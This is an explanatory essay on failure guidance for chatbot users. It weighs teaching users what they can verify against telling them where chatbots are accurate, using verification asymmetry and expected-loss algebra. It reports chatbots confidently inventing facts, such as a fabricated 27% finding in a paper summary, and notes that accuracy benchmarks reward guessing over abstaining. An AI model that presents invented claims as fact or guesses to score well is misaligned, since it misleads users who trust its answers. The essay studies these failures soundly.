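# Whether chatbot users should learn what they can verify rather than where chatbots are accurate

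## The claim that users should learn what they can check

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and requests in ordinary prose. Current chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are statistical models that developers train on vast amounts of text, at first to predict the next word. Chatbots are sometimes wrong, and people commonly call a confident, plausible falsehood from one a "hallucination". Advice to users usually covers how often chatbots are wrong, or on which subjects. A rival view holds that users most need to know where they could and couldn't catch a wrong answer.

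Chatbots make factual errors in fluent prose because grammar is easier to learn than rare facts. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces this difference to the first stage of training. Grammar and spelling recur in millions of sentences, so a model learns them almost perfectly. A particular person's birthday may occur once or never, and no pattern in other people's birthdays helps to predict it. The paper's proof uses the fact that any model that assigns probabilities to statements can also classify them as valid or invalid, by whether the probability passes a threshold. The share of errors the model generates is then at least roughly twice the share it would misclassify, so it generates errors where nothing in the training text separates true statements from false ones. In a simplified setting, if a fifth of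 birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from this stage should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays, while it will rarely get a country's capital wrong.

Later training removes many such errors, but the tests developers use to compare models encourage guessing. Most give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. When the researchers asked three popular chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for, the chatbots answered with a statistical term, an investment fund and a group purchase, all wrong. Good grammar and a confident tone don't show a reader that a text is accurate, because the model produces both whether or not the facts are right.

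Failure guidance tells users when a chatbot errs and what to do about it. Most of it has concerned the error rate, the share of a chatbot's answers of a given kind that are wrong, or its complement, accuracy. A typical example is *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, one of Microsoft's 2019 guidelines for designers of AI products, which says designers should help users understand "how often the AI system may make mistakes". *Article 13* of the European Union's AI Act similarly requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its level of accuracy and the metrics behind that figure, although these instructions go to the organisations that deploy the system, not to people typing questions into a chatbot.

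There is no single figure for how often chatbots are wrong. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) describes a test in which 57 models each received 200 invented species names, with explicit permission to answer "NA" for unknown ones. Depending on the model, between 0.5% and 92% of the names were classified anyway. The emphasis on accuracy is still understandable. Developers measure accuracy anyway, and a single number was a fair summary for older AI systems, which sorted each case into one of a few classes. Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) also wanted to know how frequently AI is wrong, though some also asked how exactly they should double-check it.

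### The error boundary

Before chatbots arrived, some researchers had concluded that users need more than a system's overall error rate to judge an individual case. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) considered AI systems that advise a person who makes the final decision, such as a doctor deciding whether a patient should enter a costly outpatient programme. They argued that the doctor needs to understand the system's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Formally, this is a function *f* that takes an input *x* and the system's output *h*(*x*) and returns "true" if the output is correct and "false" otherwise. The user forms a mental model of that function from the visible features of the case and uses it to decide whether to accept or override the advice.

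In a study of how people learn such a boundary, online workers played an assembly-line game in which an AI system called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and pressing a "compute" button instead earned and cost nothing, so accepting paid only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. In one version, Marvin erred only on small circles. One worker first learned to override small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, and eventually worked out that the colour did not matter. Workers did worse when the rule behind the errors was more complicated. When Marvin erred on 85% of the cases that fit the rule and 15% of those that didn't, workers barely learned, and the share who chose well stayed close to half.

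*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) turned the idea into a form of failure guidance. Developers would find out how a system performs on subgroups of cases and tell users, who would not have to discover this by losing money.

This scheme fits free-form text badly. Marvin's verdict is either right or wrong, and the worker either accepts or rejects it. A chatbot's answer may contain a dozen claims, eleven of them true. Neither label describes such an answer, and accepting or discarding all of it isn't sensible. Kalai and colleagues note the same problem, that responses with several vague claims complicate even the definition of a hallucination. They avoid it by reasoning about an abstract set of errors, which someone reading an answer about their tax return cannot do.

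Chatbot users also don't face a fixed set of cases. Marvin's objects differed in a handful of features, whereas a prompt can be any text, and the same prompt can produce different answers. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of their work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Because all three answers were wrong, a user could have learned to distrust the model on that question, but where the model has only partly learned the answer, one attempt may be right and the next wrong. The workers also learned from a payout after every round, whereas someone who accepts an invented reference from a chatbot may never find out. Updates also change which questions a chatbot gets right. Bansal and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that a more accurate version can make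 the human-AI team perform worse if it errs on cases where people had learned to trust the old one.

The game's designers generated the right answers at random, so that no worker could tell by looking at an object that Marvin was wrong. They did this to isolate how workers learned the boundary. Outside the game, people often can see for themselves that an answer is wrong, and the rival view is based on this fact.

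### From accuracy to checking

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put forward this view in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT's public release. They had asked it basic questions about information security, and most of its answers sounded plausible but were wrong. The danger, they wrote, is that "you can't tell when it's wrong unless you already know the answer". They still named three kinds of task for which such a system could be extremely useful. The first is tasks where the user can easily check the answer, such as debugging, since a bug is generally easy to confirm once it has been pointed out. The second is tasks where truth is irrelevant, such as writing fiction. The third is tasks for which part of the training data acts as a source of truth, such as translation.

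Translation does not fit well on that list. A person who reads no Vietnamese cannot check a Vietnamese translation, and the only reason to rely on one is that the model is good at translating. So from the start, the view had an exception for a task where users depend on the model's accuracy.

Several of the judgements about capability in the same post are out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor saw no mainstream use for language models apart from the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, and doubted that people would soon use chatbots in everyday life. By May 2026 people were increasingly relying on them for research, medical advice and schoolwork, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor were also unsure whether generating code and checking it would be faster than writing it by hand. *When will language models be good enough?*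 (2026), by the researcher Colin Raffel, cites many reports that even models which run on a home computer now make useful coding agents. In 2022 models could not handle long texts because they could hold so little text at a time. That limit has since risen rapidly, as Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) point out in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, and the usual assistants now search the web and run code by default. The statement that training involves no source of truth also needs amending, since developers now also train models by penalising wrong answers to questions with known solutions. The advice about checking does not depend on any of these judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor have continued to work on reliability, and in February 2026 their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, announced a paper that measures a "capability-reliability gap" in AI agents.

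In February 2023, Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist who works on text generation, responded to a reader who had asked whether people would accept some mistakes in ChatGPT's texts. He wrote in *How accurate do chatGPT texts need to be?* that this depends, among other things, on whether people can easily detect the mistakes. A weather forecast he had requested gave the wind direction as "NWAL", which any reader can see is wrong, and this limits the damage. Another answer said that the ARM architecture has 32 general-purpose registers (small storage slots inside a processor) instead of 31. Reiter, who teaches the subject, doubted that a student would notice that error.

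In *Better models better?* (January 2025), the technology analyst Benedict Evans describes an error of this less visible sort. He asked ChatGPT how many elevator operators worked in the United States in 1980, which the census puts at 21,982. ChatGPT gave a wrong number, then another wrong number with a link to the correct census document, and still failed when he supplied the document and explained where to look. He objected less to the wrong number than to having no way to know whether it was right without doing all the work himself. A better model would be right more often, but that didn't help him if he couldn't tell when it was right. When ChatGPT drafted an email, he could see the mistakes and fix them.

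*Generate but verify* (September 2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, discusses what was by then a standard objection to chatbots. The economist Gary Smith put it as a dilemma: someone who knows the answer has no need to ask, and someone who doesn't know it can't trust the reply. Gelman's colleague Bob Carpenter responds that Smith overlooks the difference between producing a correct answer and recognising one. Carpenter can never remember the exact commands for handling tables and drawing plots, but he can verify that they are correct when a chatbot writes them. He compares this to the class of problems that computer scientists call NP, where a computer can check a proposed solution quickly even if finding one may take a very long time. Gelman concludes that chatbots are good at generating and bad at verifying. He guesses that many of the known embarrassments, such as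 a US health department report with fake references, came from people who generated material without verifying it.

The readers who commented did not all agree. One found that verifying statements in reasonable-sounding text was much more work than writing the text. Another, who uses Claude for complex database queries, reports that the queries are usually wrong but so clearly laid out that the errors are quick to spot.

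Others have taken similar positions. Daniel Weld, a co-author of *Beyond Accuracy*, argued with Raymond Fok in 2023 that an AI system's explanation helps people only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. The same year, UNESCO printed a flowchart for universities that includes the question of whether the user has the expertise to check the output. In *Against Vibes* (2026), the computer scientist William J. Bowman treats the effort of verifying output as one of the main things that decide whether a model is useful, and stresses that this effort depends on the user. He can quickly judge code in Racket, a programming language he knows well, but would rather write C code himself. The distinction also appears in technical research. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) presents a collection of 2,728 cases that uses human judgements to separate obvious hallucinations from elusive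 ones.

### The premises and the conclusion

None of these writers sets the argument out in full. Put together from their remarks, it has four premises.

1. Harm comes from accepted errors, not from all errors. An accepted error is a wrong answer that the user takes as right and acts on. Reiter's example is a program that drafts notes of medical consultations for a doctor to correct. What matters most is whether mistakes remain in the note that enters the patient's record, and a mistake that the doctor strikes out has cost only the time it took to find.

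2. How easily users catch errors differs between outputs, and the difference does not follow the error rate. The detection rate is the share of errors that users in fact catch, by reading or by checking. Database queries that are usually wrong can have a high one. A chatbot that almost always reports census figures correctly could still have a detection rate near zero on the few it gets wrong.

3. Users can judge what they can check better than they can judge accuracy. Verifiability, in the sense that matters here, is whether this particular user has a check that would separate a right answer from a wrong one at a cost worth paying. That is largely a question about the user's own knowledge, tools and time. Accuracy depends on a system that the user cannot see into and that its developer may replace next month. Evans remarks that a better model may be dramatically better at one category of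 question than another, and that "we may not know why, or even understand what the categories are".

4. Telling users so changes what they do. They check more where a check is worth its cost, or rely less on answers that they have no means of checking.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that error rates can mislead users about where to be careful, because users may accept more errors from a kind of answer that is seldom wrong than from one that is often wrong. To show that advice about checking would do better, the argument also needs premises 3 and 4. Premise 3 means that people can apply such advice to their own case, and premise 4 rules out the possibility that the advice is true but makes no difference.

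In its strong form, the claim is that failure guidance should teach verifiability instead of accuracy, and in its weak form, that it should teach verifiability first and accuracy after that. Both forms imply that users should check the answers they can easily check, but they differ over answers that users cannot check. Evans applies the strong form to his own work. He writes that he cannot use a language model at all for a task that has definitely wrong answers if he would have to repeat all the work to find them. Under the weak form, a user in that position can still ask how often the chatbot is wrong about this sort of thing and how much depends on the answer. A traveller might reasonably rely on a chatbot's translation of a menu, while a patient with a translated dosage would want someone who reads the language to check it.

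## What makes an error hard to detect

An error's noticeability is how likely a user is to spot it on ordinary reading, without checking further. It is high for Reiter's garbled wind direction, "NWAL", and low for his example of a wrong register count. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2026) includes contradictory statements and breaches of a required format in its list of kinds of faulty chatbot output. A careful reader can find both without consulting another source, but usually can't find an invented fact that way.

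People may also call an error hard to detect when checking for it takes a lot of time, money or knowledge. A student who doubts the register count can open the processor's manual, whereas Evans could confirm his census figure only by doing the research he had hoped to avoid. Other answers, such as a birthday poem, have no source text, test, answer key or other standard outside the chatbot to judge them against.

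Feedback can come late or never. A programmer whose code crashes learns of the fault within seconds, but someone who follows bad pension advice may not find out for thirty years, and may then blame the markets instead of the advice.

An omission is hard to detect because it leaves no false sentence to notice or look up. A summary of a lease may report the rent, the deposit and the notice period correctly but leave out a clause that renews the lease automatically.

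These difficulties need different remedies. Slow, sceptical reading does not help the pension saver, and a free, instant check does not help someone who sees no reason to run it.

### Noticing and checking

An error can be easy or hard to notice, and either kind can be easy or hard to check. "NWAL" in a weather forecast is easy to notice and easy to check, since any other forecast for the same place gives the wind direction.

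In July 2026, Claude made an error that was hard to notice but easy to check. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, describes asking Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, before someone found a counterexample. Claude replied that the premise wasn't quite right and that the problem remained open. A counterexample had in fact just come out, and Cook had asked because he had seen the news. Anyone who had missed the news would have read the reply as a careful correction, but one web search would have exposed the error. Invented citations similarly look real until someone searches for them.

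Some advice is easy to doubt but hard to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a novel diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", and points out that it would take years to find out whether it benefits people in general. If a chatbot recommended the diet, most people would be suspicious, and they could protect themselves by ignoring the advice without checking it.

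Errors in mathematical proofs are often hard to detect. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to recent competition problems, written by three leading models of the time, and had experts grade every step. The grading took more than 500 hours including reviews, or about two and a half hours per solution, even though most of the graders had advanced training in mathematics and all had the official solutions. The models usually started correctly and went wrong after a few steps, so a reader who checks only the opening is likely to miss the mistake. A reader who checks only the final answer can also miss it, because a model can reach a right answer by faulty steps. One of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4, got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct. The researchers also tried AI models as graders, and the weaker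 ones marked nearly every step correct.

Warnings help most when an error is hard to notice but easy to check, because the user can check the answer and only needs a reason to do so. When an error is hard both to notice and to check, a warning won't help the user check it, so the user has to either rely on the chatbot's track record or not rely on the chatbot at all.

### Finding an answer and checking one

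Wei's essay is mainly about the difference in effort between finding an answer and checking it, which he calls the asymmetry of verification. Solving a sudoku involves trying candidates, following up their consequences and often going back. A harder puzzle takes longer to solve but no longer to check, because the checker only has to confirm that the printed clues are still in place and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9.

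Wei's example of near-symmetry is the sum of two 900-digit numbers, where the obvious check is to redo the addition. A user who doesn't need certainty can use quicker checks, such as replacing each number with its remainder on division by 9 and seeing whether the remainders add up correctly. A number has the same remainder as the sum of its digits. This test catches any single wrong digit unless a 0 has become a 9 or the reverse, but it misses two swapped digits.

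Checking a factual essay can take longer than writing it, because each date, name and causal claim needs its own check. Wei cites Brandolini's law, an internet maxim that refuting nonsense takes ten times the energy of producing it. A chatbot widens the gap by cutting the time for writing to seconds while leaving the fact-checker's work much the same. But it saves the user time only if checking its answer is faster than finding the answer some other way.

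Preparation can make checking easier. Reading through code to check it is tedious, but someone who already has a good set of tests can quickly run them on any proposed program. An answer key makes it similarly quick to check answers to a competition problem. With a list of famous Dutch footballers, a user can quickly confirm only some answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", because a name that isn't on the list may still be right. Writing tests or a key is worth the effort when many answers have to meet the same standard, as on a site of programming exercises, but a user with a single question seldom has one ready.

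Wei infers from this asymmetry that the ease of training an AI system to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which he calls verifier's law. He counts a task as verifiable if it has an agreed right answer and a developer can judge many attempts within seconds, with little noise, and preferably rank them by quality. Users may be unable to check answers that developers can. For example, a developer who trains a model on mathematics problems has an answer key, which a student who types in a similar problem lacks. The training may have made the chatbot very reliable on such problems, but the student still can't check the answer and would benefit from knowing how accurate the chatbot is.

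### A counterexample and a proof

The Jacobian conjecture shows how much harder it can be to find an answer than to check it. It concerns polynomial maps, which move each point in space to another by applying formulas to its coordinates, such as *x*, *y* and *z*, that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or squeezes a tiny region around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map doesn't crush or fold space around any point. According to the conjecture, whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map takes every point back to where it started. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* (2026) traces the two-dimensional version to Ludwig Kraus in 1884 and the general one to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939.

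On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional map for which this fails. He had found it with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The map sends the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these coordinates:

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Two calculations confirm the result. One shows that the map sends different points to the same place. For the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), the first two formulas give −1/4 and 0, and the last gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, so the point goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). The same arithmetic shows that (0, 0, −1/4) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also go there. No map can undo this one, because it would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to all three points.

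The other calculation is the determinant. It takes nine derivatives, one for each pairing of a formula with a variable, which a standard rule combines into a single polynomial. Every term containing *x*, *y* or *z* cancels, leaving −2. Doing this by hand is long but routine, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short code for it. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) uses the proof-checking program Isabelle to confirm both calculations, and is dated the day of the announcement.

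The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why such a map was so hard to find. The formulas have degree seven, so their determinant could have degree 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, and all of them have to vanish. Three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust between them, so a brute-force search was very unlikely to succeed. Someone with the formulas in hand doesn't have to search and only has to see that the terms cancel. (Tao's post gave 1,299 instead of 1,329, although the expression beside it comes to 1,329. Few readers would notice the slip, and a pocket calculator settles it.)

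A proof of the conjecture would have been far slower to check, because it would have had to cover every possible map. In November 2004 the algebraist Mel Hochster announced by email that Carolyn Dean had proved the two-dimensional case. He reported spending about a hundred hours checking every detail of the argument and concluded, "It is correct" (forwarded to a newsgroup by Agol 2004, *lectures on Jacobian conjecture*). Dean later found a hole in the proof herself (Woit 2004, update to *Proof of the Jacobian Conjecture*), and Alpöge's map leaves the two-dimensional case open. According to MathWorld's *Jacobian Conjecture*, at least five incorrect proofs have been published.

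The difficulty of a question is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of checking an answer. Alpöge's answer was quick to confirm because it came with three points and a formula that anyone could check by calculation. Computer scientists call such extra material a certificate.

### When checking is the harder part

Sudoku and the counterexample are favourable cases, and *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a much-debated online post, objects to generalising from them. People who think checking is easier than finding often have in mind NP, the class of problems Carpenter mentioned, which is roughly the class whose solutions are easy to check. Examples from NP therefore show only that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy. The post also gives a case in which checking is harder than finding. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure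 can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops.

Several commenters found this comparison uneven because it sets writing one program against judging all programs. A program without loops or calls to itself clearly stops, and a user can send back one that is too tangled to judge. One commenter suggested a better case by reversing a standard example. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) had pointed out that recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, while checking a proposed pair takes a split second. The commenter considered the claim that a given number is the product of two primes. Such a number is easy to produce, but someone who receives only the number has to factor it to confirm the claim. If the two primes are supplied as well, the check is quick.

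In the exchange most relevant to chatbot users, which was about everyday work, one commenter said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. A second commenter replied that this is true only because nobody expects reviewers or investigators to catch everything, and that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. The first commenter agreed about software but added that it is usually easy to confirm a particular flaw once someone has pointed it out. Another reader objected that fixing reported flaws one by one never shows that none are left.

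Both sides are right, but about different claims. "This line has a bug" concerns one place in the program, and running the program may settle it. "This program has no bugs" concerns every possible input. Many of the checks users have can therefore show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. This also weakens Wei's example that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working properly. A layperson can see whether a photo uploads, but not whether the site stores passwords safely.

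Omissions are hard to rule out for the same reason. A tenant who is told about automatic renewal can find the clause in the lease within a minute, but has to read the whole lease to check that a chatbot's summary left out nothing important.

Another warning from the debate was that people mostly fail to notice the errors that are hardest to verify, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. The commenter who was more optimistic about checking suggested looking at cases where the truth eventually comes out, such as a disputed software flaw that someone can prove by exploiting it. Chatbot users can do something similar by asking about things they already know.

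### The same answer for different users

In April 2026, Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a research paper he had co-written. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poems about environmental change that members of two community groups in Manchester and Bristol had written in workshops. It did not look at memory, and the figure of 27% appears nowhere in it. The summary also had the wrong year. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) explains that he caught the invented finding only because he had written the paper. He thinks that a figure such as 27% makes a sentence feel checked, and that with somebody else's paper he could not have known from the summary alone that the finding was false.

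So a sentence that was obviously wrong to one reader would have looked fine to nearly everyone else. Verifiability varies between users too. Anyone with the paper open could search it for "27" and find nothing, and Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes, or perhaps ten with some reading around it. Someone who can't get the source can't do that check. Someone who has the source but can't follow its methods can confirm that a number is there, but not that the study supports the conclusion. Verifiability also depends on the stakes, because the check has to be worth the time. Ten minutes is not long for a journalist about to print the figure, but it may be too long for someone reading out of curiosity.

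Unlike a developer's published table of error rates, a list of verifiable topics therefore cannot hold for all users. Advice about checking has to let users judge partly for themselves what they can verify.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge them, a scheme summarised in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2011). In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can inspect before they pay, from experience goods, such as wine, whose quality they learn only by consuming them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality a buyer may not know even afterwards. Repairs are the usual example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) points out that a customer who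 has paid for a repair may still wonder whether the work was necessary, or whether anyone did it.

Chatbot answers fall into the same classes. A user can judge a reworded sentence before sending it, and can find out whether a command for drawing a graph works by running it. But the user may never know whether an explanation of why a houseplant died was right. The class also depends on what the user knows, just as a mechanic can judge a repair to her own car. Learning by experience is only attractive where a mistake does little harm, and eating a wild mushroom to test a chatbot's identification could be fatal.

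The comparison is imperfect. Economists study credence goods largely because sellers who know more than their customers can profit from cheating them. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) applies this idea to companies that sell the use of language models, and finds that they have a significant incentive to exploit what customers can't verify. But a chatbot can invent a figure like the 27% without any incentive to cheat. A seller's reputation can discourage fraud, but it is a weak safeguard against errors that customers never discover.

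### Advice, taste, forecasts and long documents

Advice usually mixes claims that a user can check with a judgement that nobody can. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to take a job in another city can look up the rents and tax rates in the answer. They can't check whether moving would be better than staying, even later, because they live only one of the two lives. The outcome of their choice doesn't reliably show whether the advice was good. Omissions do particular harm here, for instance if the answer never mentions negotiating with the present employer.

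In matters of taste, the user is often the standard. A person who wants a limerick for a friend can tell on reading it whether it is funny enough. Narayanan and Kapoor held that truth is irrelevant to tasks of this sort. Judging the text is harder when it has to please someone else, as when someone who writes a wedding speech finds out what the guests think of it only while giving it.

A forecast can't be checked until the outcome is known, and even then a single case may prove little. If a chatbot puts the chance of rain at 70% and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been a good one. To judge it, a user would need a record of many 70% forecasts, to see whether it rained about 70% of the time. If it rained only 60% of the time, the record would have to include roughly 80 or 90 such forecasts before chance became an unlikely explanation for the gap. Few users will keep such a record,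 so even those who have learned what they can check will need someone else's figures on how accurate the forecasts have been.

A reader can fully check a summary of a long document against the original, but reading the original is the work the summary was meant to save. Spot checks help catch invented details, but they help less with overclaims, which Illingworth now meets more often than invented references. In an overclaim, the source is real, but the summary turns a correlation into a cause or presents a limitation as a finding. To catch this, a reader has to find the right passage and understand how much it supports. Illingworth cites a 2025 comparison of 4,900 summaries by ten models, in which most models generalised more broadly than the scientific texts they were summarising, although the Claude models stayed close to the originals.

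Checking each sentence of the summary doesn't reveal omissions, since every sentence may be true. It works better to open the document at a few random pages and see whether their main points appear in the summary. This will reveal a summary that leaves out a great deal, but will probably miss a single omitted clause. To find such a clause, the tenant can better search the lease for words that signal the most expensive terms, such as "renewal" and "penalty".

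## How error rate and detection combine into harm

A little algebra shows how much the harm depends on the error rate and how much on detection. Suppose a chatbot gets a certain kind of question wrong with probability *p*, its error rate. A user who checks the answers catches a share *d* of the errors, the detection rate. The user loses *L* from each accepted error and spends *c* on each check, both in the same unit, such as dollars or minutes.

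A user who never checks accepts every error, if ordinary reading reveals none. A user who checks still accepts the errors that the check misses, and pays for the check whether the answer was right or wrong. The expected losses per answer are:

without a check: *pL*

with a check: *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + *c*

The second is smaller than the first, so that the check pays, when

*pdL* > *c*

The left side is the average loss the check prevents. Say a builder uses a chatbot to draft cost estimates, and 10% of them contain a mistake that would cost $100 if nobody caught it. Checking an estimate against the price lists catches 80% of the mistakes. Without the check, the builder loses an average of $10 per estimate. The check prevents $8 of that, so it is worth doing if it takes less than $8 worth of time. If it takes $5 worth, the average loss, including that time, falls from $10 to $7.

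If users notice a share *n* of the errors just by reading, the check helps only with the additional errors it catches, and the condition becomes *p*(*d* − *n*)*L* > *c*. For example, a reader can tell that "NWAL" is not a wind direction without looking it up.

Premise 1, that harm comes from accepted errors, needs a small correction because only $2 of the $7 the builder still loses comes from accepted errors. The other $5 is the cost of the builder's time spent checking, and nine times out of ten the estimate being checked was right.

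Factories have long used a similar rule. The statistician W. Edwards Deming advised manufacturers to inspect every incoming part if the defective share exceeds the cost of inspecting a part divided by the cost of letting a bad one through, and otherwise to inspect none. This is the rule above with a detection rate of 100%. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists the assumptions behind it, including that the finished product will be tested and that any bad part will make it fail. People who act on a chatbot's answer often have no such final test.

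### When the more accurate output does more harm

The share of answers that become accepted errors is *p*(1 − *d*). The table applies this to six invented cases in which the user checks every answer.

| Output | Error rate | Detection rate | Accepted errors per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often wrong, errors easy to catch | 20% | 95% | 10 |
| Seldom wrong, errors hard to catch | 3% | 10% | 27 |
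| Often wrong, most errors caught | 20% | 80% | 40 |
| Rarely wrong, no errors caught | 1% | 0% | 10 |
| Chatbot before an update | 10% | 80% | 20 |
| Chatbot after the update | 5% | 50% | 25 |

The output in the first row might be clearly laid out database queries, and that in the second historical statistics. The statistics are wrong about a seventh as often as the queries, but users miss 90% of the errors in them, compared with 5% in the queries. Users therefore accept 2.7 times as many errors from the statistics. Someone who knew only the two error rates would mistakenly take more care with the queries.

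This comparison assumes that an accepted error does the same damage whether it is a wrong statistic or a faulty query. If a wrong statistic did less than about 37% of the damage of a faulty query, the statistics would do less harm. The comparison also leaves out the cost of checking. With a loss of $100 per accepted error, checking a query is worth up to $19 and checking a statistic only 30 cents. If either check costs $5, only the queries are worth checking. The expected total cost is then $6 per checked query and $3 per unchecked statistic, even though people accept three times as many errors from the statistics. The queries have the lower expected total cost only if checking one costs less than $2.

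In the next pair of rows, the output that nobody can check causes a quarter as much harm as the checkable one. Users would have to catch more than 95% of the checkable output's errors for it to cause less harm, and the checking takes effort. Anyone who followed the advice to prefer checkable answers, without considering accuracy, would choose the worse output.

The last pair shows how an update that halves the error rate can increase the number of errors users accept, if the remaining errors are harder to catch. Users accept fewer errors after the update only if the share they miss less than doubles, so the detection rate here has to stay above 60%. Whether detection falls this fast as chatbots improve is an empirical question.

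Suppose the builder's chatbot receives this update. A check now costs $5 but prevents only $2.50 of loss, so the builder stops checking. The builder's total cost falls from $7 to $5 per estimate, but the share of estimates with an accepted error rises from 2% to 5%. If customers bear part of the cost of those errors, the builder's saving may come at their expense.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse this conflict between a worker and an employer. In their standard example, a worker who does a task by hand succeeds 75% of the time. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. Suppose doing the task by hand takes 1.5 units of effort, and the worker cannot spot an AI system's errors. If the system succeeds 60% of the time, a worker who delegates loses 2.1 units on average from the extra failures,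 which is more than the effort saved, so the worker does the task by hand. If the system improves to 65%, the expected loss falls to 1.4 units and the worker delegates. The employer's success rate then drops from 75% to 65% because the system got better. The worker knows how accurate the system is, but bears too little of the loss from failures to keep doing the task by hand.

### Choosing how long to check

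The rule assumes a user either checks or doesn't, but a longer check often catches more, so the user also has to decide when to stop. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) borrows a formula from wartime research on searching for ships and submarines, in which each extra minute of searching has the same chance of revealing any remaining error. The user should continue until the harm another minute is expected to prevent no longer justifies the time.

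In Lijo's example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to repair, but wastes 600 minutes if the user accepts it. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance of an undiscovered error is above 5/590, or about 0.85%. A user who starts with an error rate of 10% reaches that point after about 12 minutes of checking, and one who starts with 2% reaches it after about 4. Both end up accepting errors in about 0.85% of cases. The more accurate chatbot therefore saves time but doesn't reduce the number of accepted errors, which quicker ways of finding errors would do.

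Lijo presents this as a formal version of Fok and Weld's argument that verifiability matters more than accuracy. The result holds only when the error rate is above the 0.85% threshold. Below it, the user should stop checking, and any further gain in accuracy directly reduces the number of accepted errors. The exact result also depends on the search formula. Under other assumptions about how quickly people find errors, the accepted share changes gradually as the chatbot improves.

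Even above the threshold, users need to know the error rate to decide how long to look for errors. Someone who thinks the chatbot is ten times as accurate as it is will stop too early. In the example, if the true error rate is above about 8.5%, stopping early saves about 12 minutes of work per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the additional errors they accept are included. Underestimating accuracy by the same factor wastes only about 7 minutes.

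Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, which checked short briefs containing nine figures each against company filings. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, though it mostly checked either every figure or none, switching near the break-even point. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. People may behave differently, but the experiment shows that a reviewer able to detect errors can still miss them when it underestimates how often they occur.

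### Why accuracy never drops out

The strong form of the claim, that users should learn what they can verify instead of where chatbots are accurate, is wrong because whether a check is worthwhile depends partly on the error rate. A user who knows that a check takes five minutes and catches most errors still can't tell whether it is worth the time without a rough idea of how often the chatbot is wrong.

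Accuracy matters even more where the detection rate is near zero. The expected loss is then *pL*, and since the stakes are usually fixed, the user can judge it only by the error rate. Checking is of little use, so the user has to decide whether to rely on the answer. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, show that if a right answer has value *V*, accepting an answer is worthwhile when the chance that it is right is at least *L*/(*V* + *L*). For a traveller who would gain as much from a correct translation of a menu as they would lose from a wrong one, a translator that is right half the time is good enough. If a mistranslated dosage would do a patient a thousand times as much harm as a correct translation does good, the translation has to be right about 99.9% of the time.

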